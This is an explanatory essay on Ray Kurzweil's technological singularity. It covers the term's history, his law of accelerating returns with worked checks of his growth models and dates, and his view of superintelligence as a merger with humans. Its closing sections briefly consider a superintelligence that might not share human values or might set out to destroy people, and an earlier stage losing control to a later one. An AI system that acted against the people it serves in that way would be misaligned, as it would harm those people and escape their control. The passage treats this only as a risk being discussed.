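# The technological singularity of Ray Kurzweil and its relation to superintelligence

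## What the word "singularity" means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point after which technology changes so fast, or minds become so powerful, that human affairs as we know them end. Writers have used the name for several different events, and some of their disagreements arise because they mean different ones. In the best-known version, the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge their brains with far greater machine intelligence around 2045. He calls this merger the Singularity.

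Kurzweil graduated from MIT in 1970, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), and became known for machines that recognise text and speech and for music synthesisers. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide public. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Progress at light speed* that it topped Amazon's science bestseller list. The jacket of the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), gives his job title at Google as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary".

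Almost every version of the idea uses two terms. Human-level AI is a machine that can do every intellectual task about as well as a person. Superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The first standard is harder to meet than it looks because it covers every task. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week quotes in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, point out that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They conclude that human and machine abilities don't lie on a single scale. If they are right, a machine could far surpass people in most fields before it matches them in the last one, so it might reach human-level AI and superintelligence at nearly the same time.

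### The meaning in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which he gives in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book (hosted by the Kurzweil Library). When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is one millionth, y is a million. As x shrinks toward 0, y grows without limit but never reaches infinity. At x = 0, y has no value because division by zero is undefined.

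Physicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole. When a massive star explodes, what remains can collapse under its own gravity into a singularity, a point that in theory has no volume and infinite density. Some distance out from the singularity is the event horizon, a boundary that not even light can escape from within, so an outside observer can learn nothing about what happens inside it. The physicist Stephen Hawking, in a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

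The comparison offers two different ideas, a quantity that grows without limit and a boundary nobody can see past. Kurzweil uses both and takes neither literally. Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that, mathematically, the curve has no break and "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In the 2024 book he wrote, "I use the term as a metaphor." He added that even a physical black hole need not contain a true infinity, since quantum mechanics has no way to account for one. He wants the metaphor to convey the boundary. He thinks people with today's brains cannot fully grasp so radical a change, though he expects them to become clever enough to adapt while it is happening.

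Someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing, but can't get back out. According to The Week, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it may likewise be impossible to tell exactly when humanity has crossed into a singularity.

### Three kinds of growth

Whether progress could become infinitely fast, even in theory, depends on the kind of growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles in the first ten years can then follow any of three patterns.

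Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 after one, two, three and four decades. To illustrate how this misleads people, Kurzweil describes a lake on which lily pads double every few days. After months of watching, the owner has seen nothing alarming, and the pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, so he goes on holiday. The pads keep doubling at the same rate as before, and seven doublings multiply them by 128, so he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish.

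In double exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. At the end of each decade it has reached 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 respectively. The numbers soon become extremely large, but the quantity remains finite at every date, however distant.

In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waiting times are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 20. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 20 years. At the end of each doubling, the quantity is 20/(20 − t) times its starting value, where t is the number of years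 elapsed. That gives 2 after 10 years and 4 after 15, and at year 20 the formula divides by zero. This is the function 1/x again, scaled by 20, with the time remaining in place of x.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 7 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

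The last two columns are easy to confuse because the doublings speed up in both. The doubling time halves once per decade in the double exponential case, but after every doubling in the hyperbolic case. The hyperbolic halvings therefore come faster and faster, and all the doublings happen before year 20.

Kurzweil claims that technology in general grows exponentially and that computing grows double exponentially. Neither kind of growth produces an infinity, so he is consistent when he denies one. But unlike a hyperbola, whose formula fixes the date at which it becomes infinite, his curve has no special date. An exponential curve looks the same everywhere once the vertical axis is rescaled to fit, and the part that seems to shoot straight up is whatever lies far above the observer's own scale. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he writes that the break will appear from "our currently limited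 perspective". The year 2045 cannot be derived from the shape of the curve alone, because it also depends on what level of computing power one decides to count as transformative.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

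Ulam says no more about it there. The sentence comes between von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and a passage on his sense of humour. Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation, and Ulam does not make clear who chose the word. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the theory of functions of complex numbers, for a point near which a function behaves more wildly than 1/x does near zero. However close to the point one looks, the function still comes as near as one likes to every possible value, so it approaches no particular one. This sense would suit an unforeseeable future better than one of infinitely fast change, but Ulam gives no sign that either man had it in mind.

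In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) gave "singularity" its present use. He was a science-fiction author and a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he later listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

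The *Omni* piece is partly a complaint about how hard it is to plot novels. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He argued that writers could therefore no longer honestly extrapolate to an interstellar civilisation, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. He returned to the theme in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and then presented it as a forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a thinking computer, from networks together with their users, from people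 joined closely to machines, or from people whose brains biologists had improved.

In the same essay, Vinge discussed Ulam's sentence but did not treat von Neumann as a full predecessor, writing that he appeared to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He drew a similar distinction in the 2001 interview, saying that both men foresaw an unknowable future, but that he did so because he expected technology to create something smarter than humans.

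Kurzweil's essay, also published in 2001, retold the history from von Neumann through Good to Vinge, but his own definition emphasized the speed of change. He defined the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a "rupture in the fabric of human history". In this he is closer to the remark in Ulam's memoir than to Vinge. His 2005 book kept this emphasis and called the Singularity a future period in which fast and deep change will transform human life irreversibly. By 2024 he had narrowed the word to the event in which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence.

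The date of the singularity depends on how the word is defined. According to the timetable on the jacket of the 2024 book, AI will pass the human level by the end of this decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and connect directly with human brains by 2045. Vinge would have called the first of these steps the singularity, while Kurzweil uses the word for the last, about fifteen years later.

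### The word today, and Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) collects their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same that week. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was in its "foothills". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to the International Monetary Fund titled "Inside the Event Horizon". Clark (2026) introduced the text in *Import AI 477* by claiming that we are in the singularity's early stages.

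Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, says these leaders share the idea of a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. This sense is looser than Vinge's, because change can be too fast for people to keep up with even without a superhuman mind. According to The Week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word.

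In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people were muddling the word's meanings and sorted the serious ones into three schools, in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) first published. The school of accelerating change, with Kurzweil as its main advocate, holds that technology helps create more technology, so progress speeds up, and does so smoothly enough that people can predict when particular inventions will arrive. The event horizon school, which is Vinge's, holds that nobody can foresee what happens once minds smarter than human exist, because that would require being as smart as they are. The intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, holds that minds able to improve intelligence will use each gain to make the next, and will rapidly reach superintelligence before physical limits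 stop them.

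## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast of a singularity on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technology progresses at least exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls that he began studying technology trends in the 1970s as an inventor. He believed that most inventions fail because of bad timing, and he wanted his own to suit the parts and markets that would exist when they went on sale. By the 1990s he had gathered data on many information technologies and concluded that they all accelerate. He thinks most forecasters miss this because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they expect roughly as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty.

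### Technology as a continuation of evolution

Kurzweil begins with biological evolution, which he regards as a process that accumulates information. He measures its progress by "order", meaning how well the information fits a purpose, which for living things is survival. He argues that order grows at an accelerating rate because evolution uses the results of each stage to create the next. DNA, for example, recorded which designs had worked, so later experiments didn't have to start from nothing. The Cambrian explosion then settled the basic body plans of animals, which allowed organs such as the brain to develop quickly. *What's Your Law?* (Kurzweil, 2004) calls this pattern indirection: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use advanced technology to create newer technology.

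Kurzweil sees technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution. Engineers, for example, design new chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips. Other animals also make tools, but Kurzweil argues that their skills soon stop improving, whereas people record every stage and build on it.

Kurzweil sees the history of life and technology as one long acceleration. The first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years, and the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands of years, and sharp-edged tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a fundamental change of method took only a century or two, and by 2001, he wrote, only a few years.

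The 2005 book supports this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall near a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. Because he could be suspected of choosing events to fit, Kurzweil repeated the exercise with fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. He calls the trend exponential, but according to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029.

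Investment provides a second feedback, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year, and its research budgets had grown accordingly. Kurzweil argues that better tools alone would make progress exponential, and that growing budgets make it double exponential.

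### S-curves and the five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil attributes long-term exponential growth to a succession of technologies rather than to any single one. He uses the word "paradigm" for one method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, then very fast, and then slow again as the method nears its natural limit. A new paradigm then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher level. Over a long enough period, the successive S-curves look like one continuing exponential.

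Computing is his main example. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil tracked price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He prefers this measure to a count of transistors because it also captures improvements in design, such as processors that work on several instructions at once. The series starts with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. Next came relay machines, including wartime codebreaking machines, and then vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS. Transistor machines were used in the first space launches, and integrated circuits are the fifth paradigm.

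Moore's law concerns only chips. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on a chip could double every 24 months. Kurzweil adds that smaller circuits also run about twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years, or doubles every year. Some people in the industry thought the trend came from the industry itself. Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, described Moore's law as a set of expectations and goals. But chip makers' goals cannot explain why price-performance was already rising exponentially in the days of relays and vacuum tubes, so Kurzweil looks for a deeper cause.

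Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and predicted that three-dimensional circuits would follow as the sixth paradigm. The brain already computes in three dimensions. Each connection between neurons performs only about 200 calculations a second, some ten million times slower than the electronics of 2001, but a hundred trillion connections work at once. One candidate he listed was circuits made of nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He claimed that a cubic inch of these circuits would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

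A series of S-curves stays exponential only if each new paradigm arrives about when the last one flattens and raises performance by a comparable factor. Suppose each paradigm improves price-performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and then stops. If a new paradigm arrives every 20 years, price-performance doubles every two years on average. If the intervals lengthen to 30 and then 40 years, growth slows even though new paradigms keep arriving. Kurzweil's evidence that the timing will hold is that it held through four transitions between computing paradigms, which is a small number of cases on which to base a law.

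Exponential growth usually ends when it uses up a resource, as when rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technological evolution draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is its own accumulated order, since each advance becomes a tool for the next. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which comes from mutations and changing environments in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is physically possible, but expects these limits to matter only after this century. His reply is weaker for money than for knowledge, because research budgets must keep growing to sustain the second feedback, and they compete with other spending. Here he relies on the further claim that better technology makes the whole economy grow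 exponentially too.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The law's most quoted consequence is that the 21st century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil derives this figure from the single assumption that the rate at which new paradigms arrive doubles every decade.

Take the rate in 2000 as one year of progress per calendar year. It then reaches 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and, after ten doublings, 1,024 by 2100. If each decade counts at its closing rate, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240. The sum is 20,460 years, which matches the claim. This way of counting is generous, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the very end of each decade. At opening rates the sum is half as large, 10,230. If the rate rises smoothly, as 2^(t/10) after t years, the total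 is the area under the curve from t = 0 to t = 100:

(10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Some of his other figures rest on the same generous count. He wrote in 2001 that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. Applying each decade's closing rate to the whole decade gives exactly that, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the first half of the third. With a smoothly rising rate, 25 calendar years bring about 67 years of progress, and the full century takes about 30. The 2005 book equates the whole twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Closing rates give almost exactly 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), while a smooth rate gives about 14.

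Kurzweil's comparison between the two centuries does not depend on the method of counting. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, each decade of the 21st century has 2^10, or 1,024, times the rate of the same decade in the 20th, so the whole century brings 1,024 times as much progress. His figure of "about one thousand times" therefore just follows directly from the doubling assumption.

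The projection depends heavily on that doubling time, which is hard to measure because progress has no agreed unit. Kurzweil uses the time between paradigm shifts, so the result depends on which changes count as shifts. If the rate doubles every 20 years instead of every ten, the total for the century, assuming smooth growth, falls from 14,800 years of progress to about 900.

### The model of 2001

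The claim about computing is more precise, because calculations per second are easy to count. For this case Kurzweil published a small mathematical model in the 2001 essay, and he revised it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. V stands for the power of computing per unit of cost, and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The model first assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

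V = C1·W

It then assumes that computing power produces new knowledge, so that the rate at which knowledge grows, dW/dt, is proportional to V:

dW/dt = C2·V

C1 and C2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge that already exists, and the solution is

W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is plain exponential growth, and V grows in the same way.

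Kurzweil's data called for something faster. By his account, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He therefore added spending on computation, which grows exponentially at its own rate g. New knowledge now depends on the power that each dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars. With all the constants gathered into one, k, the equation becomes

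dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is k·e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that growth rate over time gives

W = W0·exp[(k/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

where exp[x] means e^x. One exponential sits in the exponent of another, so this is double exponential growth.

The 2001 essay gives a different, incorrect solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by a constant amount each decade, while that of a double exponential rises by a constant factor. Suppose both curves double once in the first decade, and the double exponential's growth rate doubles every decade. The t² curve then doubles 3, 5 and 7 times in the next three decades, and the double exponential 2, 4 and 8 times. Their totals are still close after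 four decades, at 16 and 15 doublings, but after ten decades they are 100 and 1,023. The 2005 appendix replaces the incorrect expression with a true double exponential.

The mistake did not affect the forecasts, because Kurzweil took those from a separate formula that he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6·(20.40/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

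Here the year does appear in the exponent of an exponent. In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the result is 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the inner power equals 3.4, so the result is 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling times below follow from the slope of the curve at each date.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
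|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil equates the figure for 2023 with one human brain and the figure for 2049 with all human brains together. His forecasts from 2000 onward count the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Without this adjustment, the dates would fall about six years later. In the 2024 book, he describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, no longer as a curve bending upward. A straight line on this scale means plain exponential growth, and he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months.

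The fitted formula is also inconsistent with the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending, but in the formula it rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year. Spending on computing should then have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, yet Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects to a trillion dollars a year in about six decades. Extra money must have sped up progress far less than the model implies. The double exponential may still describe the data, but growing budgets do not explain it in the way Kurzweil proposes.

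Even steady exponential growth in computing power is weak evidence that better computers were speeding up the design of their successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already used V for computing power and W for knowledge in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a constant pace, with no help from computers, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, which gives an ordinary Moore's law without any feedback.

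When Moravec assumed that computers did all the research, his equation became dW/dt = e^W, and V reached infinity at a finite date. He thought V = e^W too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but V still reached infinity under weaker assumptions such as V = W². Growth became exponential only when V = W. Kurzweil's model also assumes V = W, which he calls conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. If he had included this multiplication, his model would have produced the infinite growth that he denies.

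He takes up this problem in the appendix. There he shows that whenever knowledge grows as dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejects such equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because the data up to then matched a double exponential. In their place he borrows an idea about networks. If each user's benefit from a network of n people grows as log n, the whole network is worth n × log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives

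dW/dt = W + W·ln W

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a follow-up to Moravec's note, gives the solution for growth of this form as exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that is finite at every date.

Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had valued a network at n² instead. Kurzweil considers this too high, since the internet does not become twice as useful to him when it doubles in size. This matters because a W² term in the equation would again produce an infinity. The mathematics alone therefore can't determine whether growth stays finite. Kurzweil decides the question from physics and past data, and chooses an equation that agrees.

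### From computing power to minds

To predict a date for thinking machines, Kurzweil needs to estimate the brain's computing power in calculations per second. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16. In the 2005 appendix he lowered the figure to 10^16, which would be enough to simulate what every region of the brain does without copying each neuron. Simulating the neurons and connections in detail would take about 10^19 calculations per second, because each of the 100 or so signals that cross a connection every second would need 1,000 calculations.

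These two figures differ a thousandfold, but the choice between them changes the forecast surprisingly little. Price-performance improves that much in ten doublings, so in the fitted formula the higher figure delays the date when $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a brain from 2023 to about 2031. With the sixteen-month doublings of the 2024 book, the delay would be about 13 years. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain much sooner, by 2010.

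In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls fast enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, in which he includes musical talent, moving about in the world and responding to emotion. A machine also needs what he calls the software of intelligence. He preferred to obtain it by reverse-engineering the human brain, the one working example.

Researchers would first scan the brain. They could freeze one and image it slice by slice, or scan a living one from outside with magnetic resonance. Kurzweil thought the best method would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record each connection from close by. Scientists would then work out what each region computes and write software that does the same. His example was Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system, which follows five parallel pathways from the ear and can locate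 and identify sounds in real time. Moravec and others estimated that such models need about 1,000 times less computation than the theoretical capacity of the neurons they replace. Engineers could then improve the software and run it on circuits millions of times faster than neurons.

Kurzweil argues that the brain's design is much simpler than the finished organ. A full record of one person's brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome holds only about a billion, most of them redundant. He estimates that the brain's initial design would fit into 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. The remaining complexity comes from learning and from patterns that repeat throughout a region. Scientists would therefore have to understand the patterns but not trace every connection.

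By 2005 researchers had modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. Kurzweil expected working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. This schedule was tight even on his own assumptions, because he did not expect the tiny robots that would serve as the best scanners until around 2030.

Kurzweil had already predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), before the 2005 book, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in a text conversation. He has a bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he considers much harder than those of other versions of the test. In the Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he also predicted that scientists would finish reverse-engineering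 the brain in 2029.

The 2024 book keeps the 2029 date but gives different reasons for confidence in it. It credits AI's recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and very large data sets, and points to language models such as GPT-4. Kurzweil had sketched a similar route in 2001, when he wrote that neural networks would learn to read in the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, but at the time he ranked it below copying the brain. If brain scanning fell behind his schedule, that would therefore be weaker evidence against the date than it once was.

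Kurzweil thinks that once a computer reaches human-level intelligence, it must soon go far beyond it. Machines can copy a skill that one of them has learned, whereas each person has to learn French individually. His own company spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds. Machines also have faster circuits and exact memories, and their hardware would go on improving while the brain stayed the same.

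Kurzweil sets a much higher threshold for the Singularity itself. He chose 2045 because, he says, the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The billion seems to come from his other figures. Ten billion brains, each performing 10^16 calculations per second, make 10^26 in total. When $1,000 buys that much computing, a trillion dollars, roughly the computer industry's yearly revenue in 2005, buys a billion times as much. But under the fitted formula, $1,000 doesn't buy 10^26 calculations per second until 2049. To reach the billionfold total in 2045, the world would have to spend about $40 trillion on computing that year.

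AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, doubts that the threshold marks anything in particular. According to its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it is unclear why a profound disruption should wait for a factor of a billion when Kurzweil expects human-level machines by the early 2030s. Other thresholds give very different dates. By Kurzweil's formula, a trillion dollars' worth of new computers would match all human brains by about 2026 and exceed them a millionfold by about 2042. AI Impacts suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper bound, which would make 2045 a date by which something disruptive should already have happened.

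## Kurzweil's view of superintelligence as a merger with humans

Kurzweil thinks that by 2045 people will have joined their brains to machines and will do most of their thinking with those machines. He therefore does not expect the superintelligence of that year to be humanity's rival. In his 2024 book, he wrote that AI will become an extension of people rather than a competitor.

### The six epochs

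Kurzweil presents the merger as one step in the history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. In each epoch, a new way of processing information grows out of the one before. The first epoch brought atoms, and later molecules complex enough to hold information. In the second, DNA recorded the designs of living things. In the third, animals evolved brains, which store and process information. In the fourth, the present epoch, humans also store information outside their brains, on anything from papyrus to hard drives. Kurzweil expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes the Turing test, and to see human thought merge with digital technology. In the sixth, he expects intelligence to spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

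The sixth epoch would be visible from far away. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that a species that invents computers needs at most a few centuries to fill its surroundings with intelligence, and then expands at close to the speed of light. Astronomers have seen no sign of such an expansion, so he concluded that humanity is probably the most advanced civilisation in the universe.

In Kurzweil's scheme, superintelligence is a continuation of human history. But an earlier stage does not necessarily keep control of a later one. For example, humans evolved from other animals and now decide what happens to most of them.

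### How the merger would work

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described people merging with machines through nanobots, the blood-cell-sized robots he also wanted to use for brain scanning. A person would swallow or inject billions of them, and they would travel through the capillaries and settle close to the connections between neurons. Kurzweil pointed out that electronic devices could already detect a nearby neuron firing, make it fire, or keep it from firing, all without touching it. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute had used such devices to control the movements of a living leech from a computer. Kurzweil thought that the only remaining obstacles were size and cost, and that both would be overcome by about 2030.

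The nanobots would create virtual reality and increase intelligence. For virtual reality, they would block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and substitute those of a simulated place. They would also intercept the brain's commands to the muscles, so that a virtual arm moved instead of the real one. To increase intelligence, they would communicate by radio, which would let them link distant neurons, break existing links and add electronic networks to the biological ones. Kurzweil expected them to expand human memory a trillionfold. Surgeons already implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, but an implant reaches only a few places in the brain, while nanobots could reach billions and leave on command.

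By 2024 Kurzweil had come to expect that most of the added capacity would be outside the skull. He expects brain–computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between neurons and computers, to connect the upper levels of the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain, handles abstract thought. Simulated neurons in the cloud would act as further layers on top of it, so that people could think in more complex and abstract ways than they can now imagine. They would also think faster, because digital circuits are much faster than neurons.

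The book's jacket dates this connection to 2045, but in the text Kurzweil says it will begin in the 2030s, when he expects the nonbiological part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects that ratio to reach many millions by 2045. The two figures roughly agree with his sixteen-month doubling time, which would raise a ratio of a thousand in 2032 to about a million in 2045.

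By these ratios, the merger would be very one-sided. At a factor of a thousand, the biological brain would supply about 0.1 percent of a person's mental capacity, and at a factor of a million, 0.0001 percent. The share would keep falling because the brain's own capacity does not grow.

### Four reasons for optimism

Kurzweil's oldest argument is that machine intelligence comes from human civilisation and therefore remains human. His reasons in 2001 were that people would build the machines and would copy the design from the human brain. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, an article on a website of Kurzweil's writings, says that he "finesses" the problem of runaway AI with the second reason, because machines patterned on human brains would have human morals and values built in.

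The second ground is weaker now that he credits AI's progress to better algorithms and large data sets more than to brain scans, though he can still say that machines learn from what people have written. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and added: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." But human civilisation has produced fraud and war as well as kindness, so a human origin does not determine which values a machine will have. Kurzweil (2006) acknowledged this in an article for a Terasem journal, where he wrote that the joint civilisation of people and machines "needs to embody the best of human values". He was stating a condition for a good outcome, which is not evidence that the condition will be met, and researchers who fear misalignment doubt that anyone knows how to meet it.

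His second argument relies on the market. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a TIME essay adapted from his book, Kurzweil (2024) wrote that each step toward superintelligence is "subject to market acceptance". He argued that companies build AI to solve people's problems and have strong incentives to make it beneficial. He knew this market pressure from his own speech-recognition company, where each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version then sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that.

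His example shows that customers pay for intelligence, but not that they pay for safety. Armies are also largely outside this market. In the TIME essay, Kurzweil grants that superintelligence could be decisive in war, so military powers will be tempted to race for it and neglect precautions. Competition also makes development hard to stop. In 2001 he wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to halt the development of intelligent machines. If one company held back a profitable but risky system, another could sell it.

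The third argument concerns who holds power. AI makes its users more capable whatever their values are, so Kurzweil wants it spread widely enough to reflect the values of humanity as a whole. He treats this as a goal and doesn't claim it will happen by itself. According to *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the 2005 book already preferred an open free market to secretive government programmes, and argued that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us". The review objects that this doesn't settle whose values AI will reflect. The wealthy and powerful would get the technology first and could decide whether others got it later. People also build and control nuclear weapons, and almost everyone thinks those need regulation.

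Kurzweil himself warned in 2001 that an ordinary college laboratory would soon be able to create pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Distributing such abilities widely makes it more likely that someone will use them to kill.

He therefore needs a fourth argument, that better technology also supplies better defences. Kurzweil described a chain of such defences in 2006. Nanobots would protect people from engineered viruses, and more intelligent technology would protect people from rogue nanobots, so the defence must always be more intelligent than the threat.

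Defence is difficult even against nanobots. Kurzweil imagined an attack in which nanobots first spread unnoticed through all living things, using only a minute fraction of their carbon, and then multiplied on a signal. They could destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes, so a defence would have to be in place beforehand. It might also have to consist of nanobots that copy themselves and spread everywhere, which would make it look like the first stage of the attack.

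Kurzweil found no further technology that could defend against superintelligence. If a system is more intelligent than people and bent on destroying them, he wrote, "there is really not much you can do about it". He returned to the first argument and hoped that the machines would share human values because they belonged to the same civilisation. He admitted that this was not foolproof but called it the best that people can do. The fourth argument therefore adds nothing to the first in the case of superintelligence, unless another, equally intelligent system is on humanity's side.

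### Who would be in control

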